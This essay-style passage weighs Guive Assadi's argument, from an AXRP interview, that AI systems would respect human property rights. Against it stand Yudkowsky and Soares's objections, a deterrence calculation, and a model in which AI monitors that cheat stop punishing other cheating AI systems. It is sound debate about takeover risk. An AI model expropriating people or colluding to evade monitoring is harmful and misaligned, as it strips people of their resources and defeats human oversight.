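Assadi compares people to Alaskans, who own property worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was also fighting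 a civil war at the time, so the seizures explain only part of the collapse.

Filan objected that AI systems could follow a simple rule of robbing those who contribute nothing and sparing those who do useful work. Assadi answered, much as Barnett does, that today's useful AI systems will become obsolete too, so they have a reason to oppose such a rule. This argument fails if AI systems can all upgrade themselves and stay useful.

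Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think AI systems could respect each other's property but not ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge whether to trust another AI by how it treated people.

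Assadi doubts that AI systems will understand each other so well, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems themselves. He also notes that Amazon is vastly better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. But both are subject to the same law, and history suggests that societies can protect property selectively. American settlers took enormous amounts of land from Native Americans while preserving property rights among themselves. Assadi replies that driving out the Cherokee made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened later wars. Those consequences harmed the settlers but did not stop them.

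How much people own also matters. Suppose AI systems own $100 and people own $10. Taking everything would give the AI systems $110, so they would lose on average if doing so created more than about a 9 percent chance of later losing it all. If people instead owned $100, that chance would have to exceed 50 percent to deter the AI systems. People own nearly everything today, so this deterrent would be weakest at the start, unless people could still defend themselves.

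Someone also has to punish the AI systems that cheat. In Mohseni's model, systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose honest systems leave people 10 percent of resources and cheats leave nothing. If monitors catch 40 percent of cheats and take half of what each has, cheats lose 20 percent on average and die out. But if the monitors are themselves AI systems, some of them will cheat too and won't punish other cheats. Once more than half of all systems cheat, the average penalty falls below 10 percent and cheats displace the honest systems.

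Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI system suddenly surpasses everyone else, since it would have no equals to fear. In a post last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of rapid self-improvement that might allow this at 5 to 10 percent. METR has since found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the estimate look low. But faster progress need not put one system far ahead of all the others.

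Yudkowsky and Soares allow that several AI systems might respect each other's property. Their main doubt is whether those systems would also respect people's property. The argument is therefore more promising for peace among AI systems than for human safety. But Alaska shares courts, a currency and an army with the other US states. Rival AI powers with their own armed forces would share much less, so one could seize another's mines and still protect property at home.
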